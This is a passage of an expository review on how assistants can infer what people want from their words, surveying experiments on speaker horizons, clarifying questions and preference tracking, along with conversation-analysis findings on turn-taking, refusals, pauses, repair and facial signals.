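The customer's choice between pointing out a flight and describing a preference may depend on what the assistant will do next. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, studied this choice with a game about picking mushrooms. A guide knows what each kind is worth and can give a tourist one piece of advice. The advice can be an instruction, which names a mushroom to take, or a description, which gives the value of a feature such as spots.

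The speaker's utility depends on the horizon, H, which is the number of patches the tourist will visit:

U = (1/H) × reward in this patch + (1 − 1/H) × average reward in later patches

The guide can see only the first patch. With a longer horizon, the tourist must make more decisions alone, so advice that applies to other patches becomes more valuable.

In the game, green is worth 2, red 0 and blue −2, while spots are worth 1, a solid colour 0 and stripes −1. Suppose the first patch has three red mushrooms: one spotted, one solid and one striped. A literal tourist who hears an instruction takes that kind of mushroom whenever it is there, and otherwise picks at random. One who hears a description usually picks mushrooms with the better feature. With the settings that Sumers and colleagues used for this tourist, we can work out the value of four pieces of advice:

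| Advice | This patch | Later patches | Utility, H = 1 | H = 2 | H = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the spotted red one" | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| "Spots are worth 1" | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| "Spots are worth 2" (false) | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| "Green is worth 2" | 0.00 | 1.28 | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.96 |

The instruction is best for a tourist visiting one patch, but a tourist visiting four is better off hearing about green mushrooms, even though none are in sight. The false statement about spots always earns the tourist more reward than the true one because it makes the tourist pick spotted mushrooms more reliably, so a guide who cared only about the tourist's reward would exaggerate.

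Sumers and colleagues recruited 119 people to act as guides and kept the data from the 99 who passed their checks. Each guide advised 28 tourists, who were visiting one, two or four patches, by choosing from 9 instructions and 16 descriptions. As the model predicts, they favoured instructions for tourists visiting one patch and descriptions for the others. But when they gave descriptions, they almost always told the truth, even where exaggerating would have earned the tourist more. The tourist's reward was therefore not the only thing that determined their advice. Perhaps they valued honesty, or perhaps exaggerating didn't occur to them.

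### Misjudging how far ahead the speaker is looking

A listener inferring the guide's values also has to consider the horizon, or how many patches the guide had in mind. If the guide was thinking only about the first patch, "take the spotted red one" means that it was the best mushroom there. A listener who assumes the advice was for many patches will conclude that spotted red mushrooms are among the best anywhere, although spotted green ones are worth three times as much. An assistant would make the same mistake if a user said "book the Italian place" because it was near that evening's theatre, and the assistant then kept booking Italian restaurants for months.

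Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) simulated this mistake in *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*. Their guides considered only the current patch, but the listeners assumed the guides were also considering later patches. These listeners over-generalised and did worse in later patches than a literal listener.

Their solution was to have the listener infer the horizon and the values together:

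L(w | s, u) ∝ Σ S(u | w, s, H) × P(H) × P(w)

Here w is the set of values, s is the first patch, S is the speaker model, and the sum runs over the possible horizons. An instruction is evidence of a short horizon, because guides who look further ahead tend to give descriptions. The listener therefore generalises less from instructions than from descriptions. In the simulations, this avoided the losses caused by assuming the wrong horizon.

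The human guides provided 2,772 pieces of advice on which to test the different listeners:

| Listener | Average reward in later patches |
|---|---|
| Takes the advice literally | 0.79 |
| Assumes one patch | 0.83 |
| Assumes four patches | 0.91 |
| Knows the true number of patches | 0.93 |
| Infers the number of patches | 0.94 |

A perfectly informed tourist would get 1.75. Unlike in the simulation, the listener who assumed a long horizon did better than the literal one. But this average covers all the advice, and only about a third of it was for tourists visiting a single patch, the case that caused problems in the simulation. The listener who inferred the horizon did slightly but significantly better than the one who knew it. Apparently, the guides didn't adjust to the number of patches exactly as the model predicts, so their words were better evidence of how far ahead they were thinking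 than the number of patches was.

Compared with taking the advice literally, inferring the horizon raised the average reward by 0.42 for instructions but lowered it by 0.07 for descriptions. The speaker model predicted that guides would exaggerate, so when a guide said that spots were worth 1, the listener gave weight to other possible values. But the guides were nearly always telling the truth. For descriptions, then, assuming that speakers maximise the listener's reward led to slightly worse decisions than believing them, which fits Milli and Dragan's warning about treating people as teachers.

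Advice also helped tourists who could learn from experience. Sumers and colleagues simulated learners who picked 25 mushrooms and saw what each was worth. Without advice, they ended up 12.14 points behind a learner who always picked the best mushroom available. Literal advice reduced the gap to 10.23, and learners who inferred both the guide's horizon and the values reduced it to 9.55.

### Learning over several exchanges

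A conversation usually gives the learner more than one piece of evidence. *Bayesian inference in dialogue* (Achimova, Eisemann and Butz, 2020) studied whether people combine such evidence over four rounds of a reference game. Participants saw a word that might fit several objects and the object that a listener chose in response. Because the word left the choice open, the choice was evidence of the listener's preferences. For example, if "red" fits both a striped cloud and a dotted circle, a listener who picks the cloud may like clouds or stripes.

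The researchers compared an RSA model that carried its conclusions over from one round to the next with one that didn't. The first predicted participants' judgements better than the second, and better than a model that treated all answers as equally likely. They concluded that people can, in principle, learn about others' preferences cumulatively.

A larger follow-up, *Active Iterative Social Inference in Multi-Trial Signaling Games* (Achimova, Scontras and colleagues, 2023), showed how difficult this can be. In its first experiment, 55 participants watched simulated listeners with fixed preferences, such as red over green over blue. Participants identified the favourite 86% of the time when they saw a listener choose red over each of the other colours, but only 50% of the time when they saw the listener choose red over green and green over blue. Some seemed to forget the earlier evidence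 and rank green first because the listener had chosen it most recently, though this pattern was not quite statistically significant. The instructions may have added to the confusion by saying that the listener always picked her favourite.

In the second experiment, 100 people chose the words themselves. An unambiguous word leaves the listener no choice, so her response reveals nothing about what she likes. With an ambiguous request, such as "bring something to drink", a host could learn what a guest likes by seeing what she brings. At least 55% of participants seemed to choose ambiguous words deliberately. Those who chose more informative words also learned more, and the quality of their words accounted for 46% of the variation in their scores.

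Participants in the second experiment identified the favourite 72% of the time in the harder cases, up from 50%. Achimova and colleagues attribute the improvement to the participants' more active role. But participants reached those cases only by choosing words that revealed the full order of preferences, so the improvement may partly reflect which participants reached them.

### Asking people to explain what they value

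The 2022 flight experiment interpreted what customers wrote using BERT, a small language model by today's standards. The mushroom guides had to choose from menus. More recent systems use large language models, which can also hold a conversation about what someone wants. Blair, Larson and Law built one called Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment, described in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025). They argue that people in unfamiliar situations work out their preferences by reflecting on them, so a learner can't simply observe them.

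The dialogue has four steps:

1. The user names a value, such as respect. The system shows them a varied sample of an agent's behaviour, and they explain whether each example fits the value.
2. A language model guesses which features the user is relying on and suggests others they might consider. The user responds, and can go back to the examples if their definition has changed.
3. The system finds a new example that the language model is unsure about and asks the user to judge it.
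4. The language model, with the whole conversation in front of it, judges any further behaviour on the user's behalf.

In one study, 21 people taught the system what counts as respectful behaviour when an agent gathers apples among other agents' orchards. In another, nine people taught it how a self-driving car should act when someone is bound to be harmed. The researchers compared the full dialogue with a version that collected explanations without prompting reflection, and with neural networks trained on up to 30 labelled examples per person.

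| Method | Accuracy, respect | Accuracy, driving |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue with reflection | 68% | 65% |
| Explanations without reflection | 59% | 53% |
| Network trained on that person's labels | 59% | 79% |
| Network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |

(The respect study used balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to respectful and disrespectful behaviour.)

Reflection helped in both studies, though the second was very small. The dialogue was also much better than pooled labels for learning about respect, on which people disagreed widely. Participants used 12 different features to judge respect, and only one pair used exactly the same set.

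Asking for explanations reduces the number of examples needed, but it may not save the user time. For the driving dilemmas, ordinary labels worked better. The dialogue needed only six examples but took people an average of 18 minutes. At the pace they labelled, 30 dilemmas would have taken about seven minutes, and a network trained on those labels was 14 points more accurate.

Several participants also said that the system's suggestions had led them to revise their idea of respect. They labelled the test examples after the dialogue, so some of the system's accuracy could come from its influence on the answers it later predicted. That may be acceptable if reflection helps people discover what they care about, but the accuracy figures don't show whether the dialogue helped participants do this or persuaded them to adopt a different view.

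### Deciding when to ask

Questions take up the user's time, and some answers wouldn't change what the assistant does. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a system that asks a question only when it expects the answer to improve the outcome enough to justify asking. It uses a language model to list what the user might mean, simulate their answers, and estimate how well it could act after each one.

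Suppose a diary assistant thinks there is a 60% chance that the user wants dinner on Saturday and a 40% chance that they want the cinema. The right booking is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. Booking dinner immediately is worth 0.6 on average. Asking first subtracts 0.1 but guarantees the right booking, so it is worth 0.9. If the user could correct a wrong booking with a penalty of 0.1, booking dinner immediately would be worth 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96 on average, so the assistant shouldn't ask.

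In a simulated household where an assistant cooked for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences. A model that other researchers had trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. An assistant that always asked scored about six points lower than REVOIR. In a separate question-answering test, language models that reasoned for longer generally asked for less clarification. They seem to have used the extra reasoning to improve the answer instead of checking what the user meant.

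The kind of question matters too. In a user study, *When and How to Ask* (2026) found that people looking for recommendations mostly favoured questions about general attributes at the start of a conversation, but no single way of asking suited every stage. The study measured how effective people thought the questions were, which may differ from how much the questions reveal about their preferences. *GUIDE* (Tiwari, 2026) combines Bayesian question selection with prior knowledge about a subject. In simulated conversations about investments, it made better early recommendations than a language model alone.

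### Keeping track of the answers

After people answer, the assistant still has to combine their answers. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a simpler flight task, in which the learner sees which flight the user chose in each round but no words. Before training, a language model matched the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant only about as often as chance. Training it on users' true choices raised the match to 69%, and training it on the Bayesian assistant's recommendations raised it to 84%. Those recommendations include best guesses from the evidence that turned out to be wrong, so training on them shows the model how to reason under uncertainty. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) uses a similar method for film recommendations. Its model learns to write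 down its estimate of the user's tastes and a score for each film before recommending one.

Flight preferences in these tasks stay fixed, but people often work out what they want as they talk. A shopper may start by asking for cake ingredients, then decide on a vanilla cake for twelve, and mention only when asked that it can't contain dairy. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the fixed list of weights with a changing set of goals written in ordinary language. Its system uses a language model to propose goals, compare them in pairs and drop the unlikely ones.

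One test of the comparison step used 30 multiple-choice questions. When the correct goal was among the candidates, pairwise comparison found it every time, while simpler prompts found it 56% to 63% of the time. When a model had to generate the candidates itself, accuracy fell to 33%, about the same as for the other methods, since ranking candidates is of little use if the correct goal is missing.

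Some newer systems still infer preferences by inverting an explicit speaker model. *Where and What* (2026) treats each thing a shopper says as an action taken towards a goal. To make the calculation manageable, it first sorts utterances into types, such as asking for information or comparing two products. This sorting loses the difference between "the JetBlue flight" and "the expensive flight", unless the system records the wording separately.

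Another approach lets people check the conclusions. *From Weights to Words* (2026) describes a system that asks people to choose between two options, then states in plain language what it would infer from their choice. They can affirm or edit each statement, and the system combines their edits with their choices. A shopper who took a can by mistake could say so. But editing a statement takes more effort than affirming it, so people may affirm some that are wrong.

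Much of the evidence for these newer systems comes from simulated users. In REVOIR's question-answering tests, a language model given the user's intended meaning played the user. Human annotators agreed with its decisions to accept or reject an answer in 72 of 89 cases. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tried an inattentive simulated user, and they call testing with real people an important next step. Neither simulation covers people who, like the reluctant guest, have a reason not to be frank.

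## What recordings of natural conversation show

Unlike these experimenters, conversation analysts study talk that would have happened anyway, such as phone calls between friends. They can't check what the speakers privately wanted, but they can see how they respond when a real friend is waiting for an answer.

### How conversation analysts work

Conversation analysis grew out of a dispute about how values explain behaviour. As Charles Goodwin and Heritage recount, Talcott Parsons, whose theory was the leading one in sociology at the time, argued that people absorb values from their culture and that these values drive what they do. If values alone drove conduct, inferring values from conduct would be fairly simple. Harold Garfinkel, whose dissertation Parsons supervised, objected that the theory neglected the reasoning people use to work out what others are doing and what to do next. Sacks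 and Schegloff, who knew Garfinkel, looked for that reasoning in recordings.

An analyst transcribes an audio recording, or a video if the speakers can see each other, marking where people overlap, which sounds they stretch, where they breathe in and how long each silence lasts. When the analyst notices something, such as a refusal that begins with "well", they collect similar cases and try to describe a practice that covers them. According to Schegloff in *Conversation Analysis and Socially Shared Cognition*, one test of such a description is whether it also makes sense of what happens in a single episode.

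Counting how often a pattern occurs doesn't show that it is a norm. Most people eat lunch around midday, but nobody owes an explanation for eating at three. Analysts therefore look for cases that break the pattern, and ask whether the people in the conversation treat them as violations. If someone doesn't return a greeting, and the greeter repeats it more loudly or asks what's wrong, the greeter expected a reply.

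Goodwin and Heritage describe a norm of this kind as something people use to hold one another accountable, and stress that it is neither a statistical regularity nor an inner rule that drives behaviour. People expect anyone who departs from the norm to explain themselves, and judge those who don't. The noisy-rationality formula differs because it gives the probability of each choice, whereas a norm could remain in force even if people often broke it, as long as they kept apologising.

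### Who speaks next

Sacks and colleagues describe turns as built from units, which can be as short as a word or as long as a sentence. Listeners can usually tell roughly where a unit will end, and its end is a point at which someone else may start. At the first such point, the following rules apply in order:

1. If the current speaker has selected the next one, for example by asking someone a question, that person has both the right and the duty to speak.
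2. If the current speaker hasn't selected anyone, anybody may start, and whoever starts first gets the turn.
3. If nobody starts, the current speaker may carry on.

If the current speaker carries on, the rules apply again at the end of each unit until someone else takes over. The order of the rules puts everyone under time pressure. A speaker who wants to choose who speaks next must do so before the unit ends, and anyone else who wants to talk must start promptly, before the speaker continues. This keeps gaps short but also causes brief overlaps when two people start together or a listener misjudges when the unit will end.

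In one recording, Sara asks "Ben you want some", and after he answers, she asks Bill the same thing. The names show who should speak next. When only two people are present, an invitation does this without a name. Under the first rule, the turn passes to the guest once the host stops talking, so both will hear any silence as the guest not answering. After a remark addressed to nobody in particular, they would not attribute the same silence to anyone.

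Some researchers doubt that speakers aim for one voice at a time with no gap. Levinson and Torreira (2015), in *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language*, discuss a study in which 40% of changes of speaker involved some overlap and fewer than 1% had a gap of practically zero. They reply that people don't perceive gaps or overlaps shorter than about 120 milliseconds, and that overlaps take up less than 5% of the speech. This seems a good answer, since speakers can't be expected to time their turns more precisely than they can hear.

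They also point out that the typical gap between speakers is about 200 milliseconds, but a person needs at least 600 to prepare a single word. A guest who answers that quickly must have begun preparing the answer before the host finished asking. The process claim that people compute a reward when they talk could still be true, because the guest could weigh up the evening while listening. But the guest would have little time to compare many possible replies, and a stock phrase such as "yeah, sure" would be convenient to have ready.

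### What a first turn makes due

When the second turn of an adjacency pair is missing, analysts call it "noticeably absent" to distinguish it from everything else the person didn't say. Levinson and Torreira give the example of a caller who asks whether someone will be in the office on Monday and, after two seconds of silence, says, "Probably not." The caller could take the silence as a likely no only because the question had made an answer due.

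First turns also favour one kind of answer over another. Kendrick and Torreira (2015), in *The Timing and Construction of Preference*, reproduce a well-known case in which a speaker asks whether some place has a good cook. Nobody answers for 1.7 seconds, so the speaker tries again with "Nothing special?", and the other person says "No." The first question favoured a yes, but the second favoured a no, which let the other person give a poor opinion of the cook while agreeing with the speaker. A learner that counted every no as a disagreement would misclassify this answer.

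### Accepting and refusing

Kendrick and Torreira also reproduce two invitations from a single phone call between Rose and Bea. In one, Rose asks, "Why don't you come and see me sometimes", and Bea says "I would like to" before Rose has quite finished. In the other, Rose invites Bea over for a cup of coffee that same morning. Bea's reply to this has several parts:

| What Bea says | What it does |
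|---|---|
| A breath, then "Well" | Puts off the answer |
| "that's awfully sweet of you" | Shows appreciation of the invitation |
| "I don't think I can make it this morning" | Refuses, with a hedge |
| She is running an advertisement in the paper and has to stay near the phone | Gives a reason |

The acceptance is the preferred response and has none of the parts that mark this refusal as dispreferred. According to Goodwin and Heritage, a refusal as quick and plain as an acceptance normally strikes people as rude or hostile. The delay also gives the other person time to change the invitation before hearing a no, as the speaker did with the question about the cook.

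People who refuse an invitation usually say that they can't come, not that they don't want to. Goodwin and Heritage call such reasons "no fault" accounts, because they cast no doubt on either person's sincerity or rights. This also makes it hard for a value learner to infer what the speaker wanted. Bea may have longed for a coffee with Rose or been relieved to have an excuse, and she could have given the telephone as her reason in either case. She did express a want when she said "I would like to", but she was answering an invitation that named no day, so her reply committed her to very little.

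Some refusals are quick and plain. In another call, Leslie offers Joy some frozen fruit in return for a favour, and Joy starts to protest before Leslie has finished the offer, saying she doesn't want anything. Kendrick and Torreira suggest that accepting could have made Joy's favour look selfish. Refusing bluntly was therefore gracious, and we may learn little from it about whether Joy likes fruit.

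People also often look away when giving a dispreferred response, such as a refusal. In *Multimodal Assemblies for Prefacing a Dispreferred Response*, Pekarek Doehler, Polak-Yitzhaki and colleagues (2021) found 144 replies in Czech, French, Hebrew and Mandarin recordings that opened with a phrase like "I dunno" that wasn't itself the answer. Of these, 117 introduced dispreferred responses, and in 106 of the 117 the speaker looked away from the other person. They also cite a study of English in which speakers looked away during 82% of dispreferred answers to yes-or-no questions but looked at the other person during 61% of preferred ones. An assistant that receives only the words of a conversation will miss where speakers look.

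### How much a pause reveals

Tanya Stivers and colleagues compared ten languages in *Universals and cultural variation in turn taking in conversation* (2009) and found that speakers of all ten avoid overlap and keep silences short. For answers to yes-or-no questions, they found an average gap of 208 milliseconds, with language averages ranging from 7 in Japanese to 469 in Danish, as reported in *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*. Estimates vary with the languages and the kinds of turn. Kendrick's *The intersection of turn-taking and repair* puts the most common gaps at 100 to 300 milliseconds, while a more recent study of 24 languages, cited in *Human turn-taking development*, found an average of 59.

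Refusals take longer than acceptances on average, but their timings overlap a great deal. Kendrick and Torreira timed 195 replies to invitations, offers, requests, suggestions and proposals in English phone calls. People accepted in 123 cases (63%) and refused in 72, counting any reply that contained no acceptance as a refusal. The most common delay before the first word was about 250 milliseconds for both acceptances and refusals. They differed mainly among the slow replies, with 25% of refusals starting after more than about 700 milliseconds, compared with 9% of acceptances.

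Judging by timing alone, a listener should raise the estimated chance of a refusal from 37% to 62% after a slow start, because 18 of the 29 slow replies were refusals. A quicker start should lower the estimate only slightly, to 33%, because 54 of the 166 quicker replies were also refusals.

Kendrick and Torreira then looked at how people had worded their replies, and separated plain acceptances and refusals from softened ones:

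| Reply | Number | Most common starting time | Number starting after about 700 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain acceptance, such as "What a good idea" | 87 | 275 ms | 2 |
| Qualified acceptance, such as "Yes, as far as I know" | 36 | 500 ms | 9 |
| Flat refusal, such as "Oh no" | 18 | 50 ms before the other person finishes | 1 |
| Other refusals | 54 | 325 ms | 17 |

(The last column converts their percentages into counts.)

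Only two of the 29 slow replies were plain acceptances. Kendrick and Torreira conclude that delay has more to do with how people build a reply than with whether they say yes or no.

The guest who pauses and then says "yeah, sure" has accepted slowly, and nine of the eleven slow acceptances in these calls were qualified. A qualified acceptance isn't always reluctant, though. The woman who said "Yes, as far as I know" still had to check the date with her husband. Kendrick and Torreira also counted an acceptance as qualified if the speaker sounded unenthusiastic, so the category includes both reluctance and ordinary scheduling problems. A learner would need to tell the two apart, and eleven cases are too few to learn from.

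How a reply begins may be a better clue to refusal than the pause before it. Replies that began with "well" were refusals 78% of the time, compared with 67% for "um", 60% for an audible breath, and 21% for replies with none of these.

Openings such as a breath or "well" also make it hard to say how long a pause is. Bea made her first audible sound 151 milliseconds after Rose's invitation to coffee, which is prompt, but her first word after the breath and "well" came at 767 milliseconds, which is late. Software that measured only the silence before her first sound would class her refusal as a quick reply.

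A pause long enough to suggest reluctance in one language may be ordinary in another. *Expanded transition spaces* studies conversation in Garrwa, an Aboriginal language of Australia, in which about half of the silences last more than 0.9 seconds. An assistant that took every pause of 0.7 seconds as a sign of reluctance would wrongly judge many Garrwa speakers to be reluctant.

### Everyday requests

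Most favours people ask for are much smaller than a morning visit. Rossi, Dingemanse and colleagues (2023), in *Shared cross-cultural principles underlie human prosocial behavior at the smallest scale*, studied 41 hours of video from homes and villages in eight language communities on five continents. They collected 1,100 cases in which someone needed immediate help and another person could see or hear this. Some people asked for something, such as a knife, and others visibly struggled with a task, such as reaching a light switch.

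Someone needed help about every 2.3 minutes, most often when people were cooking or doing other tasks together and least often when they were only chatting. In the cases with a clear outcome, people helped 752 times, refused 90 times and ignored the request 108 times. Rossi and colleagues describe this as helping "seven times more often" than refusing, though the ratio in their counts is slightly more than eight to one. The pattern was the same whether or not the people were relatives.

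Most people who helped said nothing, while nearly everyone who refused said something. In 57 of the 90 refusals, people gave only a reason, such as "I'm busy". Another ten included a reason and a "no", and only six were a bare "no". The rest took other forms, such as telling the person to get their own knife. People who helped almost never gave a reason. This difference is better evidence of a norm than the high rate of helping, because it shows which choice people thought they had to justify.

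The norm varies somewhat between languages. Speakers of Murrinhpatha, in northern Australia, ignored requests more often than average, though they rarely refused outright. One of the researchers speculates that ignoring may have developed there as a way to deal with persistent demands. English and Italian speakers more often said something when they helped. Rossi and colleagues connect this with how people ask in those languages. "Can you bring me a knife?" calls for an answer such as "sure" and then the knife, while "Bring me a knife" calls only for the knife. A helper who says "sure" may therefore be no more willing than one who brings the knife in silence.

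People seldom said thank you after getting the help they wanted. Floyd, Rossi and colleagues (2018), in *Universals and cultural diversity in the expression of gratitude*, examined requests in the same eight languages. They counted any expression of appreciation, including "sweet" or a nod, and found one after 51 of 928 fulfilled requests (5.5%). English speakers expressed thanks most often, after 14.5% of fulfilled requests. Speakers of Cha'palaa, a language of Ecuador that has no conventional phrase for thanks, never did so in 96 cases.

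Floyd and colleagues infer that people take small favours for granted as part of everyone's duties, and they warn against confusing gratitude with its expression. A learner that treated thanks as the sign of satisfaction would classify nearly all of these people as dissatisfied, although they had just been given what they asked for.

### Repair

People also often misunderstand one another, and conversation analysts use the term "repair" for the ways they deal with this. Schegloff explains that repair nearly always starts in one of three places. Speakers may stop to correct or clarify what they are saying. Listeners may ask about it in the next turn. Or the first speaker may realise from the reply that the listener has misunderstood, and then correct the misunderstanding. For example, a guest says that Saturday would be good, the host offers to book a table for lunch, and the guest explains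 that she meant the evening.

Schegloff argues that repair allows language to be looser. Words can have several meanings, and people can speak in metaphors, because a confused listener can always ask what the speaker meant. Models that interpret an utterance in one step, like the basic RSA model, don't include a way to ask for clarification.

Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, studied repairs that listeners start. They found 2,053 in 48.5 hours of conversation in twelve languages, one of them Argentine Sign Language, or about one every 1.4 minutes. Nearly all were of three types or combinations of them:

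| Type | Example | What the other person has to do | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open request | "Huh?" | Usually say it again | 3.7 |
| Restricted request | "Who?" | Repeat or clarify one part | 10.4 |
| Restricted offer | "She had a boy?" | Confirm or correct a guess | 13.0 |

"Huh?" takes the least work for the person asking, but it leaves most of the work to the other person. Dingemanse and colleagues found that people tend to make the most specific request for clarification they can, and mostly resort to open requests like "Huh?" when they have little to go on. Noise during the original turn, for example, raised the estimated probability of an open request from 39% to 78%. Because people tend to be specific, the request and its answer together are on average no longer than the turn they repair.

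This is some of the best evidence from recordings that speakers weigh effort, provided that they count the other person's effort as well as their own. It supports only the claim that people talk as if they weigh effort, since a habit of asking specific questions would produce the same talk. It also suggests that an assistant unsure of a request should offer its best guess for confirmation instead of asking the user to repeat everything.

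Repair depends on people being willing to finish it, and *Conversational repairs on Reddit* found that users there often start repairs that nobody completes. Even in person, repair deals only with problems of speaking, hearing and understanding. If a guest accepts an invitation with "yeah, sure" out of politeness and the host replies "Great, see you at eight", the host has understood the words, so there is no misunderstanding to repair. To correct the host's impression that they want to come, the guest would have to refuse after all.

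### What a yes is worth

These findings matter for value learning because the form of a reply depends heavily on the turn that it answers. A learner can allow for this by including that turn, f, in its calculation:

P(w | u, f) ∝ P(u | w, f) × P(w | f)

Here w is what the speaker wants and u is the reply. The first term on the right is a speaker model that depends on what reply was due, so "no" can mean different things after "Do they have a good cook?" and "Nothing special?".

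The last term is how likely the speaker was to want something, given that the other person chose to ask. People often check before they invite, as in Goodwin and Heritage's example, "Are you doing anything tonight?", which lets the host drop the idea if the answer is discouraging. The invitations that hosts do make are therefore more likely to be welcome than the ones they drop, and a learner that ignored this would underestimate how many guests want to come.

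A yes usually gives the learner less information than a no, because yes is so common. In two hypothetical villages, people agree to 90% of requests. In the first, 90% of people are willing to help, and only they say yes. In the second, only 60% are willing, but three quarters of the unwilling say yes because they are expected to.

| | Willing, before they answer | Willing, after a yes | Willing, after a no |
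|---|---|---|---|
| First village | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Second village | 60% | 67% | 0% |

In both villages, a no changes the estimate nine times as much as a yes, regardless of the norm. If a learner's probabilities are accurate, its estimate cannot rise or fall on average, so a yes, which is nine times as common, must change the estimate by a ninth as much. The norm does affect how many of the people who say yes are unwilling, which is none in the first village and a third in the second.

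The example assumes that willing people never refuse, but Bea may have refused despite being willing. If half of those who refused had wanted to help but couldn't, a no would leave an even chance that the person was willing. So although a no is usually stronger evidence than a yes, it is a more reliable sign of what a person will do than of what they want.

### What the speakers wanted

Recordings of the two villages' answers could look exactly alike, and real recordings also may not reveal what people want. In the flight-booking game, the researchers knew what their customers were supposed to want, but nobody knows whether Bea wanted that coffee. She treated her refusal as something to explain, but we can't tell from the call whether she would have gone if the phone hadn't mattered.

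Conversation analysts mostly avoid guessing what is going on in speakers' minds. Speakers can say "oh" to claim that they have just learned something, but Schegloff points out that saying it takes a stance in the conversation and doesn't necessarily reflect any event in the speaker's mind. This caution keeps analysts from reading too much into a word, but it also means that their collections seldom include the labels a value learner would need for training or testing.

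A high rate of agreement also doesn't show that people are suppressing their wishes. Rossi and colleagues studied favours that took a few seconds, among people who knew one another and would soon need help themselves. They left out formal settings and exchanges involving children. Most people probably don't mind passing a knife to a friend, and those who helped may have been glad to.

Comparing the two collections suggests that wants still matter. If we count ignored requests as refusals, people agreed to 79% of the small favours in the videos. In the phone calls, where saying yes meant committing to do something later, they agreed to 63%. Kendrick and Torreira suggest that requests for such commitments may be more open to refusal than requests for information, and they could also be more open to refusal than requests for small favours. If people said yes only because it was the expected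 answer, the size of the favour should make no difference. The comparison is rough, because the languages, settings and rules for counting a refusal differed. But it is consistent with people feeling pressure to give the expected answer and resisting it more often when agreeing would take up more of their time.

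## Experiments on pauses and question wording

In recorded conversations, several things usually change together. Bea's refusal came late, but it also came with a "well", a compliment and a reason, so we can't tell which of these would have warned Rose that a no was coming. Experimenters can change one thing and hold the rest fixed, and in a few cases they have also known beforehand what people wanted to say.

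### What a silence leads listeners to expect

Bögels, Kendrick and Levinson (2015), in *Never Say No … How the Brain Interprets the Pregnant Pause in Conversation*, tested whether silence alone changes the answer a listener expects. They took 120 invitations, requests, offers and proposals from Dutch phone calls. After each one they inserted 300 or 1,000 milliseconds of background noise from the same call, then a neutral-sounding "ja" (yes) or "nee" (no) from elsewhere in the recordings. The same yeses and noes followed short and long gaps, so tone of voice couldn't explain a difference between the two gap lengths. Thirty-two Dutch speakers listened while electroencephalography (EEG) recorded their brain activity. Only one later reported noticing anything about the timing.

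The researchers looked mainly at the N400, a dip in the brain's electrical signal about 400 milliseconds after a word begins. Every word produces one, and it is larger for words that fit the context less well. After a short gap, "no" produced a larger N400 than "yes", and the two signals began to differ within about 170 milliseconds. After a full second of silence, this difference disappeared. The listeners apparently expected a yes, and the silence weakened that expectation. The evidence that gap length mattered is moderate, because the effect was significant in the time window the researchers had chosen in advance (p = 0.032) but not across the whole second after the word began (p = 0.1).

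Bögels and colleagues had also thought that a yes might become the surprising answer after a long gap, because most of the slow replies in Kendrick and Torreira's phone calls were refusals. They found no such reversal. We can estimate its expected size by measuring surprise as the log of one over the probability. In those calls, a quick no is about 1.05 bits more surprising than a quick yes, and a slow yes is about 0.71 bits more surprising than a slow no. If the N400 followed this scale, the reversal would be about two thirds the size of the original effect, and 32 listeners might be too few to detect it. There was a difference in the predicted direction, but it appeared towards the front of the head, and Bögels and colleagues attribute it to a separate, later response.

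The researchers suggest two reasons why the expectation of a friendly answer might fade after a long pause without reversing. People hear many more quick replies than slow ones, so they may have learned the pattern for quick replies better. Or they may have a general bias towards expecting friendly answers, which offsets the effect of the pause. On this evidence, a long pause prepares a listener for a refusal but doesn't make them expect one.

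The later response was stronger for "no" than for "yes" after both gaps. Bögels and colleagues think it reflects the extra work of dealing with a rejection, which would fit the conversation analysts' view that a refusal is a dispreferred response however long it takes. But "ja" was at least five times as common as "nee" in the Dutch recordings, so listeners may have been reacting partly to a rarer word. The refusals were also bare, with no "well" and no reason given, so they may have sounded rude.

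Earlier experiments that Bögels and colleagues describe are more similar to the guest's "yeah, sure". Listeners heard invented phone calls in which one person made a request and the other answered "yeah" or "sure" after a silence. The longer the silence, the less willing they judged the second person to be. These judgements can't be right or wrong, because nobody in an invented call is really willing or unwilling. The experiments show how a host is likely to interpret the guest's pause, but not whether the host would be right.

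Pauses also have causes unrelated to willingness. People take longer to answer factual questions when they are unsure, and longer before they lie. *Working Together* (2018) reports a laboratory task in which people answered questions about objects on a screen and were slower to say no than yes. Saying that there is no blue sweater in a picture disappoints nobody, so at least some of the delay before a no must come from working out the answer.

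### What a face adds

Someone who can see the guest has more evidence about how they will answer. Emmendorfer and Holler (2025), in *Facial signals shape predictions about the nature of upcoming conversational responses*, showed 77 Dutch speakers short films of two animated women talking. In each film, one woman made a proposal, offer, invitation or request, such as "Do you want to copy mine?" about her lecture notes. The other woman's face then did one of eight things, and the film stopped before she answered. Viewers rated the answer they expected from 1 (definitely yes) to 6 (definitely no).

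| Facial signal | Estimated average rating |
|---|---|
| Smile | 1.2 |
| Dimpled cheek | 2.2 |
| Raised eyebrows | 2.9 |
| Looking straight at the speaker | 3.1 |
| Squint | 3.5 |
| Looking down | 3.9 |
| Frown | 4.3 |
| Wrinkled nose | 5.3 |

The researchers had expected the dimpled cheek to suggest a no, because it can be part of the face people make when they disagree. But on its own it looks like half a smile, and viewers interpreted it that way. A program that scored each facial movement separately could count a dimple as friendly when it was part of a disapproving face.

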